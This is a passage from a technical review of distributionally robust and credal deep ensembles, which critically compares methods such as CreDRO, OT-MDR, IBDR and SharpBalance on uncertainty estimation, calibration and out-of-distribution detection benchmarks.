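| Places365 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet | 87.7 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 91.1 |

With 20 members, CreDRO led the deep ensemble by 1.9 to 3.5 points, with standard deviations between runs of at most 0.3 points. Five CreDRO members also did better than 20 ordinary ones on every dataset. However, CreDRO changes both the training and the uncertainty score, and part of its lead comes from the latter, since the same networks scored by mutual information (EN-DRO) reached 95.7% on SVHN.

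An ensemble with an AUROC above 90% can still raise many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, the 20-member CreDRO ensemble also flagged 9.0% of familiar images in the SVHN test, 27.6% in the CIFAR-100 test and 37.2% in the ImageNet test.

Löhr and colleagues later reimplemented CreDRO as a baseline for their own method. Their ten-member version scored 97.2% on SVHN, 92.0% on Places365 and 91.8% on CIFAR-100, within 0.3 points of the original ten-member results. CreDRO's own scores therefore seem reliable, but Löhr and colleagues did not reproduce its lead when they used the same training settings for every method. The credal wrapper, which uses ordinary networks, scored 97.1% on SVHN, compared with the 94.6% that Wang and colleagues had reported for it.

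The retest also included a much harder medical benchmark. The networks learned to classify photographs of blood cells (BloodMNIST), and the unfamiliar images came from six other medical datasets.

| Unfamiliar images | CreDRO AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 76.1 |
| DermaMNIST | 60.3 |
| TissueMNIST | 36.2 |
| OCTMNIST | 14.3 |
| RetinaMNIST | 6.2 |
| BreastMNIST | 2.4 |

Four of the six results are below the 50% that random scores would give. The networks were trained on blood cells, but CreDRO gave images from BreastMNIST, a set of breast ultrasound images, a higher uncertainty score than blood cells in only 2.4% of pairs. The credal wrapper did almost as badly, at 2.5%. Löhr and colleagues' own method, which compares a network's internal features for a new image with those for the training images, reached 98.3%, so the two kinds of image can be told apart.

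This is a serious problem for the idea behind CreDRO. If something about an ultrasound image pushes every network towards the same confident answer, varying δ may not make them disagree. Despite the CIFAR-10 results, the uncertainty scores on another dataset may not even be higher for the inputs that should be more uncertain.

### Accuracy and calibration on familiar images

CreDRO can also make a single prediction by averaging its members' probabilities, as a deep ensemble does. On the CIFAR-10 test set, these averaged predictions had an accuracy of 96.37% and an ECE of 0.0038, compared with 95.69% and 0.0051 for the deep ensemble.

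The calibration gain is small, at 0.13 percentage points, with standard deviations between runs of 0.08 points for CreDRO and 0.04 for the deep ensemble. Both ensembles were very well calibrated. The calibration figures don't use the credal set. They also come from familiar images, so they don't show whether CreDRO's confidence would stay accurate on shifted data.

The accuracy gain is larger relative to the variation between runs, but its cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues attribute it to robust training, since CreDRO's individual networks were also more accurate. Averaged over the three runs, all 20 scored between 95.2% and 95.6%, compared with 94.1% to 94.5% for the ordinary networks used by the credal wrapper.

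However, one of those 20 CreDRO members has δ = 1, so it weights every training example equally, as an ordinary network does. Yet it was also about a percentage point more accurate, which the top-δ loss can't explain. Something else about the training probably differed, which would also fit the much stronger ordinary networks in Löhr and colleagues' retest.

Training on the top half of each batch made ordinary ResNet50 ensembles less accurate in the 2024 experiments, whereas in the 2026 experiments the member with δ = 0.5 reached 95.4% accuracy, higher than any ordinary network. Both results could be right, because the architectures and training schedules differed, but they don't support a general claim that the top-δ loss improves accuracy.

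CreDRO's members disagreed slightly less on familiar images than the credal wrapper's did, with probability intervals about 0.018 wide on the CIFAR-10 test set, averaged over the ten classes, compared with 0.021. Less disagreement on familiar images can make unfamiliar ones easier to detect. But more accurate networks also tend to agree more, so the narrower intervals may have the same unexplained cause as the accuracy gain.

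### Telling clean images from damaged ones

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate clean test images from copies damaged by blur, noise and other corruptions. The damaged sets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, have five levels of severity. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned pretrained ResNet50 networks for 20 epochs. For CIFAR-100, they trained wide residual networks, which have more channels per layer than a standard ResNet, from scratch for 200 epochs. They averaged the results over 15 runs.

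The main comparison is between CreDRO and the two other ensembles that use a robust loss, CreDE and EN-DRO. CreDRO detected the damaged images better than both on CIFAR-10-C, and better than EN-DRO on CIFAR-100-C. This is good evidence that CreDRO is the best of the three, but little evidence of how much robust training helps compared with ordinary training.

CreDE has no result on CIFAR-100-C. Its intervals were about a tenth as wide as CreDRO's, and the general-purpose optimiser used to find the highest and lowest entropy had great difficulty with such a small set. The missing result is probably due to the optimiser rather than a basic limit of CreDE, because the levelling method above finds the highest entropy however narrow the intervals are, and the lowest entropy is always at a corner of the set.

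On CIFAR-100-C, detection did not improve steadily as the damage got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the severity levels reflect how bad the damage looks to a person, which needn't match how much it affects a network. They add that researchers haven't agreed on whether detection should improve steadily.

Löhr and colleagues examined the size of the credal sets instead of the AUROC. They used damaged versions of CIFAR-10 and the blood-cell images, with CreDRO among their baselines. As the damage to the blood-cell images worsened, accuracy dropped sharply, but the baselines' credal sets grew only slightly. On CIFAR-10, too, those sets grew less than those from Löhr and colleagues' method. An uncertainty score can rank damaged images above clean ones and still greatly understate how much less reliable the predictions have become.

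### Tissue slides from other scanners

Detecting an unusual image is only useful if the network is likely to be wrong about it. The Camelyon17 test measures this more directly and closely resembles the hospital example. The task is to decide whether a small image tile from a breast-cancer patient's lymph node contains tumour tissue. The tiles come from 50 slides from five medical centres in the Netherlands.

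| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Scanner make | 3DHistech | 3DHistech | Philips, Hamamatsu |
| Tiles | 383,406 | 110,561 | 255,968 |

Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet34 networks and repeated the experiment five times. They then removed the most uncertain test tiles, which a hospital might send to a pathologist, and measured accuracy on the rest. They used the width of the probability interval as the credal score because the task had only two classes, and earlier work had found that width works better than the entropy difference for two classes.

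Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 tiles correctly, and we reject the 20 tiles it is most uncertain about. If those 20 include 8 of the 10 mistakes, accuracy on the remaining 80 rises to 97.5%. If they include only 1 mistake, it falls to 88.75%, which is worse than the 90% expected from rejecting tiles at random.

CreDRO had the highest accuracy on average across rejection rates, ahead of the deep ensemble and CreDE. CreDE's accuracy fell as the rejection rate rose. Its uncertainty scores were low overall and barely differed between wrong and correct predictions, while CreDRO's were noticeably higher for wrong predictions.

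A method can do well on this test simply by being more accurate before any rejection. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues also calculated the gain as a share of the greatest possible gain:

$$\frac{A(r)-A(0)}{100\%-A(0)}$$

where A(r) is the accuracy after rejecting a fraction r of the tiles. In the example above, going from 90% to 97.5% gives 0.75. CreDRO still performed strongly on this measure, so its advantage doesn't come only from better initial accuracy.

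This is CreDRO's most persuasive result, because the shift is realistic and the test counts actual mistakes. But it doesn't confirm that CreDRO works because its members assume different amounts of shift. The training set contains no tiles from Philips or Hamamatsu scanners, so reweighting it can't give those scanners a larger share. Robust training could still help indirectly, for example if the hardest training tiles have unusual colours or contrast and the new scanners produce similar tiles. The experiment doesn't test this, and it compares CreDRO with only two other methods on one medical task.

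### Computing time

Training five CreDRO members on CIFAR-10 took 6,568 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, about 5% longer than the 6,260 seconds for a standard ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra time to sorting the losses. A member with δ = 0.5 uses gradients from only half of each batch, so a more specialised implementation might reduce the extra time. CreDE, which needs extra outputs that CreDRO does not, took 6,760 seconds.

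On CIFAR-10 test images, the five networks made their predictions in 1.9 seconds, but finding the highest and lowest entropies for the uncertainty score took another 116 seconds. Wang and colleagues call this overhead marginal. It is small compared with the training time, but it matters for a system that has to answer quickly. A faster method for finding the highest entropy, such as the levelling procedure, would probably remove much of the delay, and using mutual information instead would avoid the search.

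### Predicting numbers instead of classes

All of these experiments involve classification. Wang and colleagues outline how CreDRO might work for regression, where the network predicts a number such as a temperature, but have not tested it.

Each member would predict a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and would train on the highest losses in each batch as before. There are no classes to give lower and upper probabilities, so the credal set would consist of all weighted mixtures of the members' distributions. With equal weights, the mixture has the mean and variance that a standard deep ensemble uses:

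$$\mu_G=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu_i\qquad \sigma_G^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2\big)-\mu_G^2$$

If two members predict 10 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the combined prediction has a mean of 12 and a variance of 5. Of that variance, 1 comes from the members' own uncertainty and 4 from their disagreement. The credal set would contain mixtures with every mean from 10 to 14.

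Turning such a set into an uncertainty score is harder. According to Wang and colleagues, credal methods are less mature for regression than for classification, with fewer studies of how to measure uncertainty or evaluate results.

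## Ensembles made robust to perturbed inputs or weights

DRE, CreDE and CreDRO all search for the worst case by reweighting the training examples. Other methods weight the examples equally and search for the worst small change to the images or the networks' parameters.

### Adversarial examples in the original recipe

The optional step in the original deep ensemble recipe was already a robust loss of this kind. For each training image, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues computed how the loss changes with each pixel, then moved every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

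$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Training then minimized the sum of the losses on x and x′, using the same label for both. The default ε was 1% of the input range, or 2.55 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

For example, a linear classifier with inputs a and b might classify by the sign of 2a − b. The point (1, 0.5) has a score of 1.5 and, if its label is positive, a cross-entropy loss of 0.20. With ε = 0.1, the step moves it to (0.9, 0.6), where the score is 1.2 and the loss is 0.26. No other change of at most 0.1 per input raises the loss more. An image has thousands of pixels, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score.

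Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, connected this kind of training to DRO. Their ambiguity set is a ball in Wasserstein distance, which is the least average cost of moving one distribution's probability to where another has it. They replace the hard limit on distance with a penalty λ per unit of cost. If labels stay fixed and c is the cost of moving an image, the worst case becomes

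$$\max_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda W_c(Q,P)\big\}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta,x',y_n)-\lambda\,c(x',x_n)\big\}$$

where P is the training distribution. The search over distributions splits into a separate search for each image, because each one pays only for its own move. Suppose the cost is squared distance and the loss near an image rises by g per unit of distance. The best move is then g/(2λ). With λ = 5, an image with g = 1 moves by 0.1 and one with g = 4 moves by 0.4.

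The step in the ensemble recipe is a cruder version that effectively puts no penalty on changes of up to ε per pixel and an infinite penalty on larger ones, so every image gets the same allowance. It also approximates the worst change with a single step, which is exact only for linear models. Half of the training loss comes from the unchanged images.

A Wasserstein ball can contain images that are not in the training set, whereas reweighting only changes how much each training image counts. If a hospital's new scanner makes every scan slightly darker, reweighting the old scans won't produce darker ones, but slightly perturbing them can. However, the ball contains only images close to the training images, so if those are digits, it won't include letters.

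### What the adversarial step added

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the step with different numbers of networks. On handwritten digits, it improved accuracy and two measures of the predicted probabilities at every ensemble size, and it worked better than moving the pixels in a random direction. On house numbers (SVHN), it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as they added networks. They did not test it on ImageNet because of the computation it required.

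It gave no significant benefit on ten regression datasets either. On one of them, a ship propulsion dataset, a single network's negative log-likelihood (lower is better) worsened from −5.65 to −4.08.

When ensembles trained on digits were tested on letters, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose slightly faster with ensemble size if the members had adversarial training. That entropy includes each member's own uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that the members disagreed more.

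Later work seems to have dropped the step. For example, the standard deep ensemble in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a set of networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Dropping the step is understandable, since it needs an extra gradient computation for every batch and its benefit was uneven.

### Taking the worst case over parameters

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method from 2021, perturbs the parameters instead of the images. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters:

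$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

SAM favours flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.30 at distance ρ, and another has a loss of 0.12 that rises only to 0.14. Ordinary training favours the first and SAM the second. Networks at flat minima often do better on new data.

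Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, extend SAM from one setting of the parameters to a distribution over settings. Their method, OT-MDR, takes the worst case over a Wasserstein ball around that distribution:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\tilde Q:\,W_d(\tilde Q,\,Q_\phi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\tilde Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big]$$

For an ensemble, $Q_\phi$ puts equal probability on each of the M members. With a single member and a suitable distance, the formula reduces to SAM.

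In practice, OT-MDR randomly splits each batch into two halves. It moves an ensemble member's parameters in the direction that increases the loss on the first half, then twice as far in the direction that increases the loss on the second half, adding a little random noise each time. It then computes the gradient of the whole batch's loss at these perturbed parameters and uses it to update the original ones.

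The objective does not encourage the ensemble members to differ. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues solve, each member can move at most ρ, so the worst case for the ensemble is the worst case for each member separately. They acknowledge that they use no explicit diversity term and rely on the random splits and noise to make members differ. The noise had to be small because larger amounts reduced accuracy.

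They compared ensembles of five ResNet10s, ensembles of three ResNet18s, and ensembles that mixed three architectures (ResNet18, MobileNet and EfficientNet). The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent. The paper gives no ECE for the SGD ensembles.

| Ensemble | Data | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, SAM | Accuracy, OT-MDR | ECE, deep ensemble | ECE, SAM | ECE, OT-MDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
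| ResNet10 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Mixture | CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNet10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| Mixture | CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 4.7 |

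It's unclear why the "deep ensemble" and "SGD" columns differ, since independently trained SGD networks are a deep ensemble. OT-MDR's accuracy was 0.3 to 5.7 points above the SGD column, the stronger of the two, and at most 1.9 points above SAM.

The calibration results look much better, but the baseline figures are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues say they calculated ECE after temperature scaling, but on CIFAR-10 the deep ensembles' ECE almost equals their error rate in every row (7.2 and 7.3, 6.4 and 6.3, 11.1 and 11.0). An ensemble that was nearly 100% confident about every image would produce this match, but temperature scaling should correct such overconfidence. The standard ensemble in the CreDRO experiments had an ECE of only about 0.5% on the same dataset. The table is therefore weak evidence that OT-MDR improves calibration. Nguyen and colleagues also report no test of these ensembles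 on unfamiliar images.

### A term that pushes members apart

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, add the missing diversity term. Their method, IBDR, adapts a large pretrained network to a new task using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. An ensemble of four members therefore needs only four small sets. Leaving out a penalty on large parameters, the objective is

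$$\min_{\mu,\;\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{\theta_i'}\big(\ell(\theta_i')-\alpha D(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})-\lambda c(\theta_i,\theta_i')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Each of the K members has parameters $\theta_i$, equal to its learned centre $\mu_i$ plus random noise. The inner maximization finds nearby parameters with a high loss and a low diversity D from the other members, $\theta_{-i}$. The paper's formula adds αD instead of subtracting it, which would push the members together. Pham and colleagues describe the aim as pushing them apart, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

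Each member's probabilities for the wrong classes form a vector, which is scaled to length 1. D is the determinant of the table of dot products between these vectors. For two members, this is 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between their vectors. Suppose the image shows a cat and the wrong classes are dog and fox. If one member gives them 0.3 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.3, then D = 0.64. If both give 0.3 and 0.1, then D = 0. The members can all favour "cat" and still be diverse, because D depends only on the probabilities for the wrong classes.

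Because of the scaling, a high D on training images needn't mean that the members disagree much. If one member gives the two wrong classes probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 and the other gives them 0.0001 and 0.0003, D is again 0.64, although both members are almost certain of "cat" and their mutual information is practically zero. With four members, D is always zero unless there are at least four wrong classes. As defined, D can't affect yes/no questions, which have only one wrong class.

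Pham and colleagues tested IBDR on VTAB-1K, a set of 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, and on six sets of common-sense questions with the language model LLaMA-2 7B. The table gives averages in per cent. The VTAB-1K accuracies are recalculated from the individual task scores, because the paper's average for one LoRA network (68.4) doesn't match them.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, one LoRA network | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Accuracy, IBDR | ECE, one LoRA network | ECE, deep ensemble | ECE, IBDR |
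|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB-1K | 72.0 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 17 | 20 | 14 |
| Common-sense questions | 77.72 | 77.33 | 79.66 | 18.05 | 19.34 | 12.27 |

IBDR beats the deep ensemble on both measures, but the deep ensemble did worse than a single network. On an object-counting task, the ensemble scored 46.6% and the single LoRA network scored 82.9%. Averaging equally well-trained networks shouldn't lower the score by 36 points, so something probably went wrong in training the ensemble. IBDR's 1.8-point lead over one network on VTAB-1K is a more believable estimate of its benefit. On the common-sense questions, two other uncertainty methods had a slightly lower ECE than IBDR, at 11.85% and 12.12%.

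Pham and colleagues removed the diversity term on three image tasks, and accuracy fell on all three. On a texture dataset, it fell from 71.7% to 67.2%, or to 69.2% with the radius that worked best without the term. They did not test the diversity term without the perturbation, so the perturbation's contribution is unknown.

Their test on unfamiliar images doesn't compare their method with any others. They show that a network trained on CIFAR-100 has low confidence on SVHN, whereas one trained on SVHN has high confidence. To test whether a network can detect unfamiliar images, they would need to compare its scores on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

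### Why robust members can agree more

Lu and colleagues found that SAM makes ensemble members more alike. They trained ensembles of three ResNet18 networks with different values of ρ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. As ρ increased, the individual networks reached flatter minima and were more accurate on corrupted images, but their predictions differed less from one another. On CIFAR-10, three measures of diversity gave the same result.

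Networks inevitably disagree somewhat less as they improve, since two networks that are always right can't disagree. One of the measures therefore divides the members' rate of disagreement by their average error rate. This ratio fell too, so the members shared more of their remaining mistakes, and averaging the members removed a smaller fraction of the errors. The effect was stronger in narrower and sparser networks, which is relevant to sparse ensembles like DRE, although DRE doesn't use SAM.

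To explain this, Lu and colleagues analyse a linear model with squared loss. Along a direction where the loss has curvature a, each step of ordinary gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. With a simplified form of SAM, the factor is

$$1-\eta a-\eta\rho a^2$$

The gap between two members that started from different seeds shrinks by the same factor. With η = 0.1, a = 1 and ρ = 0.5, ordinary training leaves 12% of the gap after 20 steps (0.9²⁰) and SAM leaves 4% (0.85²⁰). The variance of their predictions along this direction is proportional to the square of the gap, so SAM makes it about ten times smaller.

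This shows that SAM erases the effect of the random start faster, but the model has only one minimum along each such direction, so ordinary training would eventually erase it too. A deep network has many minima, and the analysis doesn't show that SAM leads different seeds to the same one. The experiments are better evidence for deep networks.

A similar argument applies to perturbed images. If two networks classify a training image correctly, and no change of up to ε alters either prediction, they must agree on every image within ε of it. Adversarial training aims to create such regions with the same ε for every member, which leaves the members fewer ways to differ. CreDRO instead gives each member a different δ so that their predictions can diverge when the mix of data changes.

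If ensemble members still disagree on new classes, agreeing more on familiar ones doesn't harm detection. Lu and colleagues measured diversity on corrupted images from familiar classes, so their results don't show whether SAM also reduces disagreement on new classes.

### Giving each member different images to be robust on

Their remedy, SharpBalance, trains each member with SAM on part of the data and with ordinary training on the rest. Each member ranks the training images by the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to its parameters and selects a top percentage. It then uses SAM on the images that the other members selected. With three members and a cutoff of 20%, each member uses SAM on between 20% and 40% of the data, depending on how much the other two members' selections overlap.

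Images with a large gradient tend to be those the network gets wrong or is unsure about, so the selection probably resembles the top-δ rule, except that SharpBalance doesn't drop the other images. If all the members select the same images for SAM, this source of diversity disappears.

The theorem supporting SharpBalance covers a simpler procedure, in which each member trains only on a randomly chosen part of the data. Members then differ in their data as well as their seeds, which gives more diversity for the same sharpness. SharpBalance trains each member on all the data and doesn't choose subsets at random, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

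SharpBalance ensembles were more accurate than SGD and SAM ensembles on clean and corrupted versions of all three datasets, and their advantage grew as the corruption became more severe. Training took about 1% longer than with SAM. Lu and colleagues also tried giving each member a different ρ, much as CreDRO varies δ, but SharpBalance did significantly better. These comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the restored diversity improves calibration or detection of unfamiliar classes.

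## Which part of the gain comes from the robust loss

CreDRO makes two changes to a standard deep ensemble. It trains the members with different values of δ, and it scores their disagreement by the entropy difference of a credal set instead of mutual information. Its lead could come from either change, or from an unintended difference between its networks and those in the standard ensemble.

### Training and scoring

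Two baselines in the 2026 comparison each make only one of these changes. EN-DRO uses CreDRO's training but scores the networks by mutual information. The credal wrapper uses ordinary networks but builds the same box credal set as CreDRO. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues report for five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble (ordinary training, mutual information) | Credal wrapper (ordinary training, entropy difference) | EN-DRO (robust training, mutual information) | CreDRO (robust training, entropy difference) |
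|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.4 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Places365 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet | 87.7 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

Robust training adds nearly 3 points on SVHN and about 1 point on each of the other datasets, whichever score you use. Switching the score to the entropy difference adds 0.9 to 2.0 points, regardless of how the networks were trained. Averaged over the five datasets, CreDRO beats the deep ensemble by 2.7 points, with about 1.4 coming from the training and about 1.3 from the score.

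With mutual information as the score, the training gain on four of the datasets stays between 0.8 and 1.2 points for ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 members. On SVHN it varies more, at 2.9, 1.8, −0.1 and 0.9 points. With 15 members, EN-DRO scored 95.2% and the deep ensemble 95.3%, so robust training did not help there without the credal score.

CreDRO's 2.1-point lead over the credal wrapper on ImageNet, one of the larger leads at 20 members, is also probably about twice as large as it should be. When the ensembles grew from 15 to 20 members, the credal wrapper's score fell from 89.9% to 89.0%, and the scores of the three other credal baselines with results at both sizes fell by about as much. The deep ensemble, EN-DRO and CreDRO each rose by 0.2 points. Adding five networks shouldn't hurt one group of methods and help the other, especially as the credal wrapper and the deep ensemble both use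 ordinary networks. A different sample of ImageNet pictures might explain the difference.

The scoring gain also has two parts. One comes from replacing mutual information with the entropy difference of the convex hull, and the other from using the larger box as the credal set instead of the hull. On SVHN, five robustly trained networks scored 95.3% with mutual information, 96.0% with the hull's entropy difference and 96.6% with the box's. The split is similar on the other datasets. With 20 members, the box adds only 0.2 to 0.4 points over the hull, and most of the gain comes from replacing mutual information.

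The box makes less difference to false alarms. At the threshold that flags 95% of the Places365 images, a five-member CreDRO ensemble flagged 30.4% of familiar images with the box and 30.5% with the hull. Wang and colleagues attribute the box's higher AUROC to a wider relative gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. But that gap shrinks as the ensemble grows, from 0.882 to 0.859 on SVHN, while the AUROC rises from 96.6% to 97.4%, so a wider gap does not reliably indicate better ranking.

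The scoring gain doesn't show that credal sets are necessary. In the 2024 CreDE experiments, the entropy of the averaged prediction also beat mutual information for ordinary ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The 2026 comparison leaves out that score, which might have produced much of the same gain without a credal set.

The scoring gain is easy to attribute because it comes from applying two scores to the same kind of network. The training gain comes from comparing different networks, so it measures the effect of the robust loss only if everything else about their training was the same.

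### Almost any δ works equally well

If disagreement between members helps detection because they assume different amounts of shift, making those assumptions more similar should weaken detection. Wang and colleagues tested this by raising $\delta_G$, the smallest δ in the ensemble, from 0.5 to 0.9. The last row shows the credal wrapper, which should match CreDRO at $\delta_G=1$ because every member would then train on the ordinary loss.

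| $\delta_G$ | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.7 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 89.6 |
| 0.8 | 96.3 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 96.1 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| 1 (credal wrapper) | 93.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 88.8 |

At $\delta_G=0.9$, the five members keep 115, 118, 121, 124 and 128 images from each batch of 128. The most conservative member drops only the 13 easiest, so a group that makes up 10% of the data can make up at most 11.1% of the images it keeps. The range of δ is a fifth as wide as at $\delta_G=0.5$. If the gain had shrunk in proportion, the SVHN score would have been about 94.4%, but it was 96.1%. On the other four datasets, the scores at 0.9 and 0.5 were identical.

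Wang and colleagues attribute the stability to CreDRO's use of several levels of assumed shift, which makes the choice of the most extreme one matter less. This would be convincing if the other members covered a wide range at every setting, but at $\delta_G=0.9$ all five use values between 0.9 and 1, so none is trained with much assumed shift.

Changing the spacing of the δ values also had little effect. One alternative to equal steps puts more members near 0.5 (0.5, 0.53, 0.63, 0.78 and 1), and another puts more near 1 (0.5, 0.75, 0.85, 0.93 and 1). With both, the AUROC stayed within 0.3 points of the equal-step result on every dataset.

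The scores are flat from δ = 0.5 to 0.9, then drop by 1.0 to 2.3 points between 0.9 and 1. The effect of δ could in principle be this abrupt, but I see no reason in the top-δ loss why dropping a few easy images would produce the full benefit. A simpler explanation is that the networks in the last row differ in some other way.

The top-δ loss also has a side effect that could be mistaken for robustness. Late in training, most images have almost no loss. Suppose a batch of four has losses of 0.001, 0.003, 0.4 and 1.2. The ordinary average is 0.401 and the top-half average is 0.8, almost exactly twice as much. The two images that drop out were contributing practically nothing, so the main effect is to double the gradient. If g is the ordinary gradient, η the learning rate and κ the strength of the L2 penalty, an update is then approximately

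$$\theta-\eta\Big(\frac{g}{\delta}+\kappa\theta\Big)=\theta-\frac{\eta}{\delta}\,\big(g+\delta\kappa\theta\big)$$

At this stage, a member trains much like an ordinary network with a learning rate 1/δ times as high and a penalty δ times as strong. For δ = 0.5, the learning rate is doubled and the penalty is halved. Some of the variety among CreDRO's members may therefore come from these different training settings, which have no connection to distribution shift. Training each member on the ordinary loss multiplied by 1/δ would test this.

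### An ordinary member that is too accurate

The accuracy of the individual networks also suggests an unintended difference between the CreDRO and credal wrapper runs. In the 20-member CreDRO ensembles, even the member with δ = 1, which trains on the ordinary loss as the credal wrapper's members do, was more than a percentage point more accurate than those members. Accuracy also didn't change with δ, since the ten members with the smallest δ and the ten with the largest both averaged 95.4% on CIFAR-10 test images. Networks in the CreDRO runs are therefore more accurate whether or not they use the robust loss.

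A difference in training set-up would explain this, but that difference is only inferred. Wang and colleagues describe the same main settings for every method: 200 epochs, batches of 128 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and gradually falls. They produced the baselines with public code from earlier work on CreRL, another credal ensemble. Their accuracies and standard deviations for CreRL's members 15 to 20 match those in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* to the third decimal place. New networks with new seeds would be very unlikely to reproduce all twelve numbers. The CreRL results probably come from that paper's 2025 runs, or from repeats with identical code and seeds, and the other baselines may have a similar origin.

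If Wang and colleagues trained CreDRO separately, a small difference in setup could have given its networks an advantage. They might have used a different software version, saved the networks at a different point in training, or held back a different amount of data for validation. In their 2026 experiments, Löhr and colleagues held back 10% of the training images (5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000) and kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss.

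The CreDRO runs may already include the networks needed to check this. Each ensemble has one member trained with δ = 1, which is an ordinary network, so three runs at each of four ensemble sizes should have produced twelve. An ensemble of these, scored by the entropy difference, would be a credal wrapper with the same set-up as CreDRO. Training five new ones would take less than two hours on the processor that Wang and colleagues used for their timing tests.

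### The same comparison with shared settings

The retest by Löhr and colleagues comes closest to this check. It used ten-member ensembles and the same training settings for both methods. The first two columns of results below show the original ten-member figures, and the last two show the retest figures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Textures contains photographs of surfaces.

| Unfamiliar images | Credal wrapper, original | CreDRO, original | Credal wrapper, retest | CreDRO, retest |
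|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.6 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Places365 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| TinyImageNet | – | – | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| MNIST | – | – | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Textures | – | – | 95.0 | 95.0 |

CreDRO's lead disappeared because the credal wrapper improved, while CreDRO's own scores barely changed. Credal ensembling, which takes the convex hull of the outputs of ordinary networks, also improved, from 94.9% to 97.0% on SVHN. You would expect this if the ordinary networks in the original comparison were weaker than they needed to be.

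The only remaining lead is 0.4 points on MNIST, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points. When both ensembles are scored by interval width instead, CreDRO leads by 0.5 points on SVHN, 0.3 on MNIST, and 0.1 or less elsewhere. Robust training may still help slightly, but by much less than the one to three points in the original comparison.

On the blood-cell benchmark, where both methods did very badly, CreDRO's average AUROC was lower than the credal wrapper's on all six unfamiliar datasets, by 0.1 to 7.8 points. The largest difference was on TissueMNIST, where the standard deviation between runs was 10 points for the credal wrapper and 6.5 for CreDRO. The six tests also use the same networks, so their results aren't independent.

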